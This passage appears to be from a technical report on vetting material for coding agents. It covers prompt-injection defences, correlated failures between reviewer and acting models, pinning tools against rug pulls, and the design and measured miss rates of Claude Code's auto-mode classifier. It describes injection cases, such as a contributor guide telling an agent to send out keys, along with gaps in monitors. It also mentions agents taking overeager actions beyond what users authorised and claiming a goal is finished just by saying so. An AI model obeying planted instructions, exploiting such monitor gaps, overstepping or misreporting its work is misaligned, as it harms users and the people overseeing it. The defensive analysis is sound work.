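The simplest defence is to tell the reviewer that everything it inspects is untrusted data. Yang and colleagues instruct their scanner never to follow directions in a file or tool response, and never to let them change its plan or suppress a finding. The harness also adds text from these sources to the conversation in a form that cannot create new tasks or end the scan. This restriction gives the best protection against the scanner obeying such directions, because it works even if the model doesn't follow its instructions. Yang and colleagues don't report testing whether the design resists manipulation. *Scan Before You Install* (2026), which describes a scanner for skill packages that is given a similar instruction, acknowledges that the instruction doesn't establish that the scanner resists manipulation.

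Instructions are less reliable against false beliefs. In Thornton's test, a warning not to trust comments reduced the number of vulnerabilities that the commercial models missed only when misleading comments were present from 14 to 4. Shahriar and colleagues tried a similar warning against forged details about a code change and its author. The table shows the share of previously detected vulnerabilities that each model then called safe:

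| Model | Forged details, no warning | Forged details, detailed warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 6% |
| GPT 5.2 | 33% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 25% |
| LLaMA 4 | 93% | 88% |

The same warning helped two of these models a lot, did little for LLaMA 4 and made Claude's results worse. Liu and Gao found that even an improvement in one model may not carry over to new examples. Rewording each assurance as a claim to verify raised one DeepSeek model's accuracy from 64% to 82% on the functions they used to choose that wording. On new functions, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. A developer who picks the best of several warnings should retest it on new examples.

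### Withholding claims that nobody can verify

The harness could instead remove misleading text before the reviewer reads it. Cloudflare recommends stripping comments from code, and Liu and Gao, summarizing related work, report that separating code from unverifiable comments worked better than telling models to distrust the comments. Thornton advises against stripping comments because it hurt weaker models. DeepSeek Chat, for example, detected 93% of the vulnerabilities with the misleading comments present and 89% after the harness stripped all comments.

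That is weak evidence against stripping comments. The model also scored 89% on code that never had comments, and Thornton treats the difference between 89% and 93% as statistically insignificant. Still, comments often explain what code should do, so a reviewer without them may not notice when the code does something else. Liu and Gao found a similar drawback with analysis notes. Removing all assurances did not help the model when the assurances were false, and it reduced the detection of vulnerabilities by 10 points when they were true.

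The harness can remove only some of the material that might mislead the reviewer. The reviewer can learn little about what a particular line does from its author's name, job title and number of past contributions, so removing them should do little harm. Descriptions of a change are harder to do without. Shahriar and colleagues suggest hiding them while the model judges whether the code is secure, then using them to judge whether it does what its author intended, but they didn't test this.

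The acting agent will read the comments too, so if the harness removed them only from the reviewer's copy, nobody would check them for hostile instructions. The date library needs two reviews in separate sessions. In one, the reviewer reads the code without comments and judges what it does, and in the other, the reviewer reads all the text and looks for instructions to the agent. Thornton tested a related arrangement that ran each review with and without comments and combined the findings. It detected 96.1% of the vulnerabilities at twice the cost, but it also included the false alarms from both runs, which Thornton didn't count.

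### Checking assurances against their source

The defence with the best evidence is to check each claim before the main review. Liu and Gao's version works as follows:

1. A separate model call receives the code and a list of claims about it.
2. The model marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, and quotes the lines that decide the matter.
3. The harness keeps the confirmed claims and labels the unclear ones.
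4. It lists the refuted claims separately, under a heading which says that the code contradicts them.
5. The reviewer audits the code with these results in its prompt.

Liu and Gao fixed this procedure in advance and ran it once on 300 new pairs of functions. It raised the DeepSeek model's detection of vulnerabilities from 54% to 66% when the functions came with false assurances, and didn't change the model's accuracy when the notes were true. A Qwen model improved by 6 points, which was not statistically significant. In earlier trials, showing the reviewer the refuted claims worked better than silently removing them, so a false assurance can help the reviewer once it has been exposed.

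The harness must keep the quotations in step 2 away from the acting agent, as it must with any reviewer's report. The checker also reads untrusted files and can make mistakes, but its job is narrower than the reviewer's, and the harness can confirm that each quoted line exists.

The harness can test a claim that all tests pass by running them in a sandbox, but it cannot determine from the setup script whether a security team approved the script. For that, it has to find a record of the approval outside the repository and confirm that the record covers this exact version. If it finds no such record, it should withhold the claim or mark it as unverified.

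The harness should also run any static analyser itself instead of accepting a report that came with the repository. When Thornton gave models static analysis findings and asked them to verify each one, the models detected 96.9% of the vulnerabilities, including 47% of those they had missed before. But Thornton had already confirmed that static analysis could detect every vulnerability in the test. Liu and Gao's true notes raised accuracy by only about 2 points, so the benefit on harder code may be small.

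Evidence also needs a clear label. When Chen and colleagues didn't show which restaurant each review described, the models cited that gap in about 60% of their false alarms. Adding labels removed this complaint and greatly reduced false alarms, though some models still rejected correct work. In a repository, the equivalent label is a file name and line number for each piece of evidence.

### Keeping the policy and file access out of the material's control

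A repository may contain its own rules for reviewers. Many coding agents automatically load a project's instruction files, so a developer who uses one as a reviewer could let whoever wrote the date library set the standard for judging it. Yang and colleagues avoid this by keeping the detection criteria, including when not to report a finding, in the scanner's own prompt. They don't measure the benefit, but task wording had a large effect in Shahriar and colleagues' study, which is a good reason not to let an attacker control it.

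The project's stated purpose is harder to exclude, because the reviewer needs it to judge what behaviour is normal. The user's request can supply part of that context. If a developer asks for a date-parsing library, the reviewer has reason to question a setup script that reads private keys, whatever the project's documentation says about the script.

Yang and colleagues restrict their skill scanner's file access to the target folder. This protects the developer's private files if the scanner is misled, but it does not make the verdict more accurate. The scanner also limits how much of a file it reads and shortens very long outputs. The harness should record what these limits leave out and treat it as unreviewed, so that a "safe" verdict never covers text the scanner didn't see.

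## When the reviewer and the acting agent fail together

The reviewer may catch a hostile instruction in the date library's contributor guide, and if it doesn't, the acting agent may still ignore the instruction. The harm comes when the reviewer doesn't catch the instruction and the agent follows it. How often this happens depends on how often each model fails and whether they tend to fail on the same material.

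### The joint-failure rate

Consider a large set of harmful items. Let p₁ be the share that the reviewer passes, and p₂ the share that would cause harm if the agent met them with no reviewer in the way. For each item, let A be 1 if the reviewer fails and 0 if it doesn't, and let B record the agent's failures in the same way. The correlation between A and B is

ρ = [P(both fail) − p₁p₂] / √(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

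The numerator is the excess of joint failures over the rate for independent checks, and the denominator is the standard deviation of A times that of B. Rearranging gives

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

If each model fails on 10% of items, the square root is 0.09, and the results are as follows:

| ρ | Both fail | Share of the reviewer's misses that cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
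| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At ρ = 1 the reviewer is useless, because it misses exactly the items that the agent can't handle.

Correlation matters more as the models improve. If both error rates fall to 1%, a ρ of 0.5 gives a joint rate of about 0.5%. That is 50 times the rate for independent checks, compared with 5.5 times when the error rates are 10%.

When the reviewer and the agent have different error rates, even a small correlation ρ can be serious. They can't both fail more often than the more reliable one fails, and this keeps the maximum ρ below 1. If the reviewer misses 1% of items and the agent would fall for half of all items, ρ can be at most about 0.1. At that value, every item the reviewer misses fools the agent and causes harm.

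For sabotaged code, p₂ may be close to 1. An agent that runs the setup script without reading it provides no second barrier, so the joint failure rate is p₁, whatever ρ is. The correlation between reviewer and agent therefore matters mainly for hostile text and for code the agent would examine before running. For other code, the second barrier has to be another check, and the same formula applies to any two checks.

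### Why failures coincide

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. The method works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1984 and described the experiment in a 1986 journal article, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested version.

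Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while the test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Sharing a university did not explain the overlap in failures. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from California failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times. The correlation between their failures (ρ) was only 0.22, so even a modest correlation can greatly increase joint failures when failures are rare.

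Some students had made the same mistake. For example, four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is false when the computer rounds its results. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They caution that their result covers a single small program, and that several versions may still be better than one. Supporters of the method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. People have recently begun trying the method with programs written by language models, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

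Hard cases alone can produce a substantial correlation. Suppose that 90% of harmful items are easy, and each of two checks misses 5% of them. The other 10% are hard, and each check misses 55% of those. The checks fail independently within each group. Each check then misses 10% of harmful items overall, but both miss 3.25%, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.25.

Language models have other reasons to fail together. Developers train them on much of the same public text, and two models from one developer may share a base model and training methods. The reviewer and the agent also read the same misleading comments.

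An attacker can make the problem worse by choosing material that defeats both models. If 1% of the attacker's ideas would get past both, an attacker with access to copies of both models would need about 100 attempts on average to find one. At a joint rate of 5.5%, it would take about 18. A low ρ on a fixed test set therefore means that an attacker needs more attempts, but it is a poor guide to how often both models will fail on material an attacker has already selected.

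### How often models share errors

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
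| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |

A third dataset, in which 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, also showed correlated errors.

Models agreed more often when they came from the same developer, and also when both were more accurate. On HELM, a shared developer raised agreement by 2.2 percentage points. In the same regression, two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two models of average accuracy. On Hugging Face, the figures were 6.6 points for a shared developer, 7.6 for a shared architecture and about 5 for higher accuracy. Two strong models from different developers are therefore still likely to share errors.

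These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both fail. They don't measure how often both fail, so they are not values of ρ. A yes/no verdict has only one wrong answer, so two reviewers that both fail always agree.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure closer to ρ, called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

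Observed agreement is the chance that two models give the same answer, calculated from the probability each assigns to every option. Expected agreement is the same chance for two independent models with the same accuracy. For two yes/no checks that have equal error rates and give plain verdicts, κ equals ρ.

Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and the cause is still unclear.

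Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key. Each judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the analysis controlled for their accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). A reviewer of the date library might make the same error if a similar model had written the code. The study shows an association, but nobody has yet tested whether making a model less similar to its judge lowers its scores.

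Newer models share errors too. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured ρ itself for 15 models from nine families, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table also shows how often two models would fail together at each ρ if each model failed on 10% of items.

| Questions | ρ, same family | Both fail | ρ, different families | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of easier benchmarks | 0.528 | 5.8% | 0.459 | 5.1% |
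| MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark | 0.402 | 4.6% | 0.380 | 4.4% |

Choosing a reviewer from another model family reduces joint failure only slightly, and the rate is still more than four times the 1% expected from independent checks. Switching from the same model to a different one reduces it much more. In a separate comparison, Chen found a ρ of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model and 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. At error rates of 10%, those values would give joint failure rates of 8.2% and 4.8%.

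Studies of other tasks also find that models' errors overlap heavily. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 between small models' errors in estimating quantities, with no clear difference between pairs from the same family and pairs from different families. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

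#### Evidence from security and code review

The evidence from security is less complete. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) had five models search computer logs for signs of an attack. They raised 37 distinct false alarms, of which only one came from two models and none came from three or more. But little overlap is to be expected, because the logs contain many harmless events that a model could wrongly flag. Missed attacks are the failures that matter here, and the study did not compare them because a model that flags nothing leaves little to analyse.

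Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, measured misses directly by planting 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by the same model found 56 errors, one by GPT-5.4 found 64, and both missed 65. These counts give a ρ of about 0.31. The figure is approximate because an automated matching procedure decided which errors each review had found, and nobody checked the matches by hand. Most of the errors were ordinary mistakes unrelated to security.

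#### More than two checks

A developer who adds a third check can't calculate the joint-failure rate from ρ alone. Suppose three checks each miss 10% of items, and each pair misses 1% together, as independent checks would. All three could fail together on anywhere from 0% to 1% of items, whereas full independence would give 0.1%. In one of Chen's tests, all 67 models got the same 5.2% of mathematics problems wrong. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%.

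Chen therefore recommends measuring joint failure directly. For the date library, the developer could give the same harmful items to the reviewer and to an unprotected agent in a sandbox, then count the items on which both fail. If there were none among 300 items, the developer could be 95% confident that the joint failure rate for that kind of material is below about 1%. None of these studies measured joint failure for a reviewer and an acting agent.

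### One model in two roles

A reviewer can catch prompt injections that would mislead an agent running on the same model. Shi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 in both roles. Attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent about 55% of the time, but the reviewer missed only 0.13% of injected results. These results don't support the assumption that using the same model for both is the worst choice.

The likely reason is that the agent is trying to complete a task, and an injected instruction looks like part of it, whereas the guard is looking for injected instructions. Similarly, the DeepSeek model in Liu and Gao's study caught far more false assurances when asked to check them than it did during an audit.

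This result mostly reflects the guard's low error rate and provides little evidence about correlation. The agent may well have obeyed every injection the guard missed, but the joint failure rate could not have exceeded the guard's miss rate of 0.13%, even at the highest possible ρ. The attacks also used fixed wordings, and an attacker who faces the same model in both roles needs to study only one model.

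Asking the same question in a fresh session helps much less than asking a new question. Song compared Claude's reviews from the session in which it wrote the material with its reviews from a new session. The two kinds of review shared 59.9% of their findings, about as much as repeated reviews of the same kind. Reviews by Claude and GPT-5.4 shared 46.1%, and reviews by Claude and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash shared 36.5%.

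Shared weights are a bigger concern when the reviewer and the acting agent have to make the same judgement. If a date library's setup script steals keys in a way that is hard to spot, the reviewer has to work out what the script does, and so does a careful agent before running it. A gap in the model's knowledge of how Python packages install could cause both to miss the theft.

### A reviewer from another family

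*The End of Code Review* (2026) and *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) both warn that a model family may have the same blind spots when reviewing code as when writing it. The second paper acknowledges that none of the studies it cites tested a plain writer-reviewer pipeline.

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review both sets. The reviewer couldn't run the code and returned either the original or a corrected version.

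| Writer | Reviewer | Failed drafts fixed | Working drafts broken | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | None | – | – | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 84.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | – | – | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 82.8% |

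The reviewer's ability mattered more than its family. GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two thirds of its own failures, although some of those fixes may have been lucky second attempts. When it reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed no more failures than Claude did and broke four times as many working solutions. In vetting, refusing a harmless repository is the equivalent of breaking a working solution. Review by Claude also raised the cost of each GPT-5.5 solution from 19 to 44 cents.

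In Song's results, one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so this is not strong evidence for mixing model families. Gemini 2.5 Flash overlapped least with Claude but scored no higher than Claude overall. A weak reviewer can have low overlap with a strong one just because it misses errors that the strong one finds.

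Voting is a poor way to combine models of unequal accuracy. Chen formed every group of three from the 15 models, and on MMLU-Pro a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%. But when Chen combined models of similar accuracy, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points.

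A harness can block material if either reviewer flags it, instead of taking a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that similarly turned signals red whenever its two programs disagreed. A weak reviewer then can't overrule a strong one, but it can add false alarms.

The following table estimates the trade-off. It assumes that each reviewer misses 10% of harmful items and flags 5% of harmless ones, and that ρ is the same for both kinds of error. The last column uses the bell-curve model from signal detection theory to estimate how many harmless items a single reviewer would flag if the developer lowered the reviewer's threshold to reach the same miss rate.

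| Reviewers | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged | Harmless items flagged by one reviewer with a lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Same model twice, ρ = 0.80 | 8.2% | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| Two different models, ρ = 0.42 | 4.8% | 7.8% | 10.4% |
| Two independent reviewers, ρ = 0 | 1% | 9.8% | 27.4% |

Running the same reviewer twice is barely better than lowering its threshold, which adds no expense. Adding a different model of equal ability brings a real gain but doubles the cost of review. A developer with one strong reviewer and one much weaker one would probably do better to use only the strong one and adjust its threshold.

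### Another view of the same material

A developer can also keep the same model and change its input. In *Enhancing LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection via Representation-Aware Logical Ensemble*, Grasso, Liguori and colleagues (2026) trained small models to find vulnerable C and C++ functions from three views of each function: its source code, its syntax tree (the grammatical structure) and its control-flow graph (the possible orders of execution). Each view was better for some kinds of vulnerability. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 73% for the best single view and 78% for all three combined.

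A syntax tree also normally leaves out comments, so a false assurance in a comment can't influence a model that sees only the tree. Large models may gain less from the structural information itself. In a preliminary test by Liu and Gao, models made almost no errors about the local structure of a function, and their mistakes were in judging whether it was safe.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, published a stricter version of the idea in October. They worked with formal specifications, which state in logic what a program should do. A model translates a plain description into logic, and the problem is to know whether it has understood the description. Their method works as follows:

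1. The model writes ten draft specifications.
2. Ordinary software cuts the drafts into fragments and builds two small formal languages from them. Both languages can express every draft, but the same specification has a different structure in each.
3. The model writes ten new specifications in each language.
4. A solver, which is a program that proves logical statements, looks for a specification in one language that is equivalent to one in the other. The method accepts only specifications with such a match.

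The model has to work out twice how to express the task, so it should be less likely to repeat a mistake. Dai and colleagues tested this by measuring how often pairs of wrong specifications were wrong in the same way. They also compared the method with choosing the most common specification from 30 attempts.

| Benchmark | Same error, one language | Same error, two languages | Tasks with an accepted answer, most common specification | Tasks with an accepted answer, two languages |
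|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 25.23% | 21.88% | 73.27% | 29.81% |
| LiveCodeBench | 10.07% | 5.72% | 48.77% | 8.76% |

Shared errors became less common but didn't disappear. The specifications the method accepted were correct more often than those from the best alternative, by a relative 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench. However, the method gave no answer for most tasks and used 1.4 times as many tokens as choosing the most common specification. Many of those refusals were justified, because the drafts included a correct specification for only 39.17% of HumanEval+ tasks and 12.97% of LiveCodeBench tasks.

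A vetting stage that refused most repositories would be useless, so the method won't transfer directly. A milder version might work for the date library's setup script. One session could list every file and network address the script uses, another could record what each line does, and ordinary code could compare the two. A mismatch would lead to a closer look instead of an automatic refusal. Dai and colleagues didn't test anything like this. A call that both sessions overlooked would still get through.

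### Checks that don't use a language model

A check without a language model can be much weaker than a second reviewer and still help as much if it misses different items. If the reviewer misses 10% of harmful items and a rule-based scanner independently misses half, 5% get past both. Adding a second strong model whose misses correlate with the reviewer's at ρ = 0.42 would give about the same result.

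The scanner's false alarms can cancel this benefit. Grasso and colleagues also tested Flawfinder, a traditional static analysis tool, on a set in which half the functions were vulnerable. Its accuracy was 53%, barely better than guessing. At that accuracy, a tool that caught half of the vulnerable functions would also flag 44% of the harmless ones, and a developer who refused everything it flagged would lose them.

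Static analysis can work better as part of a larger system. *Does Teaming-Up LLMs Improve Secure Code Generation?* (2026) combined several models with static analysis and produced up to 47% more secure code than single models, including in cases that individual models consistently got wrong. The comparison changed both the number of models and the tools, so it doesn't show how much the static analysis contributed.

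Narrow checks in ordinary code, such as comparing a package with its published checksum, have the best balance of errors because they are almost never wrong. But they cover only the defects someone has thought to write a rule for.

The developer also has to keep the checks separate. If the reviewer reads the scanner's report before giving its verdict, it can repeat the report's mistakes, as happened with Liu and Gao's false assurances. The harness can avoid this by collecting the reviewer's verdict first and combining it with the scanner's result in ordinary code. The reviewer then misses some of the help that accurate findings can give, so a developer who wants that help too could run a second review that includes the report and let it add flags but not remove them.

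## Checks that continue after the verdict

If a reviewer approves the date library on Monday, the verdict covers only the files as they were that day. By Wednesday, a maintainer may have released a new version, or the setup script may download something different from the same address. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and it can occur even if the reviewer never makes a mistake.

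### How a verdict expires

Tool servers can change without the user noticing. *ETDI* (2025) uses the term "rug pull" for a provider's malicious change to a tool that the user has already approved. In its example, a tool fetches a new desktop wallpaper. The provider later makes it search the user's documents for financial files and upload them, but keeps the name and version number, so the user isn't asked to approve it again. A provider can also leave the description alone and change the code behind it, or make many changes that are each too small to raise an alarm, as *MCP-38* points out.

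Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured how often tool servers change. The study covered all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 with more than one. About half of those 8,900 (51.1%) had changed their description, packages or network addresses. In 40.6%, the meaning or destination of an entry had changed while its identifiers stayed the same. For most of these, only the description had changed, which is usually harmless. But 370 servers, or 4.2% of the 8,900, had moved their remote address to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine migrations, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

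At least half of the servers that changed did so within a day of first publication. Servers probably change more often than these figures show, because the registry doesn't record tool definitions.

A package's behaviour can change while its files stay the same. If the date library's tests download another package each time they run, the reviewer's verdict covers the download command but not the package it fetches. Willison (2026) raised a case like this in August and doubted that any version of Claude Code's auto mode could protect against it.

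A web page may also change between the reviewer's visit and the agent's. The harness can avoid this problem by fetching the page once and giving both models the same copy. That works for documentation, but not for a site the agent has to operate, such as a booking form.

The agent also changes its own environment when it installs dependencies, edits files and saves notes. Pirch and colleagues write that agents like OpenClaw can even add skills or modify their own code as they work. They also note that one skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the context, so a verdict from one setting may not hold in another. An injection saved in the agent's memory can outlast the session, as in the SpAIware attack, and Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* warns of the same risk in a project's instruction files. The harness should therefore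 scan memory and instruction files at the start of each session, including any the agent wrote itself.

### Pinning and re-scanning

The usual way to detect a change is to compare hashes. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. The harness hashes exactly what the reviewer inspected and stores the result with the verdict. Before each use, it computes the hash again. The verdict still applies if the two hashes match; otherwise, the harness withholds the material and sends the new version to the reviewer.

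For the date library, the harness can use the Git commit identifier, which is a hash of the project's contents and history. The dependencies need a lockfile, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, including the packages that other packages need. A version number alone is weaker, as the wallpaper example shows. For a tool server, the harness can hash the tool names, descriptions and input formats that the server sends on connecting. Kraishan also recommends pinning the server's host and asking the user to consent again if it changes.

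A re-scan can focus on what has changed, since reviewers find harmful changes more easily when they see them one at a time. The harness should also compare each new version with the last fully reviewed one, because a series of small changes may be suspicious only when taken together.

Frequent re-scanning produces more false alarms. If a developer uses ten tools that each change once a day, and the scanner wrongly flags 5% of harmless versions, the developer will get a false alarm about every two days. Staying on old versions avoids these alarms, but the developer then misses security fixes.

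A developer can read a locally installed tool's code and pin its version, but a remote server's operator can change the code at any time without changing the tool list the server sends. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its own directory on an ongoing basis. It advises treating all others as untrusted and trying them on fake data first, though a trial shows only how the server behaved that day.

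Pinning a tool also doesn't pin the data it returns. A sound GitHub connector can still load a hostile contributor guide. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool results as they arrive, although this takes time. After a hostile result causes a leak, the log may show only a successful, authorised request.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode combines this kind of live inspection with an action check. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each command or file change, but users approved 93% of the requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the replacement:

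1. The agent proposes a tool call. Fixed rules allow calls that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project, which the developer can review later.
2. Most other calls, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at release. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the same model considers the same input again with written reasoning and makes the final decision.
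4. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.
5. If the call runs, a probe scans the result before the agent reads it. When the result looks like an attempt to hijack the agent, the harness adds a warning and passes the result on.

A warning leaves the hostile text in place, so the classifier provides a second barrier. Suppose the date library's contributor guide tells agents to send the developer's keys to a stranger's server. If the agent tries to comply despite the warning, the classifier compares its command with the request to fix a date bug and should block the command.

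The rules for auto mode's classifier forbid running code cloned from outside repositories but allow the agent to install packages that the project already declares. In March 2026, Willison pointed out that this exception leaves the agent unprotected when those packages are unpinned, and cited an attack that same day involving the package LiteLLM.

### What the classifier does not receive

The classifier's input contains the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes everything else the agent wrote, as well as all tool results.

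Anthropic removes the agent's text because the agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved an action. Another check in Claude Code is open to this kind of persuasion. A separate evaluator decides whether the agent has reached a goal the user set, and it judges only what appears in the conversation. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that the agent can satisfy a vague goal such as "finish the project" just by saying that it has finished.

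The harness removes tool results because most hostile text enters through them. The classifier rarely needs them to judge an action; sending private keys to an unknown server, for example, is wrong whatever prompted it. But without tool results, the classifier loses information about where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or invented it.

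Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on overeager actions, which are attempts to help that go beyond what the user authorised, when the input included the agent's messages and the tool results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when given only tool calls, but it also blocked some actions the user had plainly requested.

Leaving out the reasoning makes other kinds of misbehaviour harder to catch. In OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, monitors that read only an agent's reasoning did significantly better than monitors that read only its actions and final answers. Anthropic regards the two approaches as complementary. A monitor that reads reasoning can catch bad intentions behind harmless-looking actions, while an action check still works if the reasoning conceals the intention.

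Despite the restriction, hostile text can still reach the classifier through the tool calls that a misled agent writes. Sub-agents also need further checks. When one agent delegates work to another, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the task looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task against the user's own request at delegation, while that request is still available. It checks the sub-agent's actions again before the results go back, in case the sub-agent was misled by something it read.

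### The classifier's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data theft attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 500 independent checks would have an 87% chance of at least one false block. Developers can tolerate that because a false block usually requires only one retry.

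In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks for a pull request to be cleaned up has not agreed to have its history overwritten.

The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

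These figures don't measure the probe, because all three datasets consist of actions and the probe works on tool results. The figures therefore can't show how often an injection would get past both checks, which also depends on how often the two fail on the same attacks.

### Auto mode and human approvers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode by default from 14 August, and an October update extended the default to most Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code starts in manual mode if auto mode is unavailable, so the agent isn't left unchecked.

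The main evidence for the change is an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran. They also gave the same commands to auto mode. Anthropic's published counts lead to this table:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
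| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode caught 89% of the commands and the testers caught 13.6%. Adding the testers as a second check would have stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. The two checks' failures were only weakly correlated (about 0.09), but that helps little when one check misses 86% of cases.

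Testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own code, because nothing of theirs was at risk in the test environment. Fatigue also made them less careful. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. People may do better with fewer and more important decisions. In ordinary use, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve but only 3% of individual permission requests.

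Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for riskier work.

Two outside companies tested auto mode with attacks. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions, and Anthropic used some successful ones to improve the classifier. The classifier's miss rate then fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including a set Anthropic never saw. Much of the improvement came from giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. Its input is therefore no longer limited to messages and tool calls.

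Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the same models without extra safeguards fell for only 0.09% of attacks on average, so the test could hardly show what auto mode added. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when the model had full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's comparable review mode, which is better evidence about action review in general. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, so none of these results shows how well auto mode would resist an attacker who adapted to it. Willison reported in late August that outside researchers had since found auto mode fallible.

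### Agents with aims of their own

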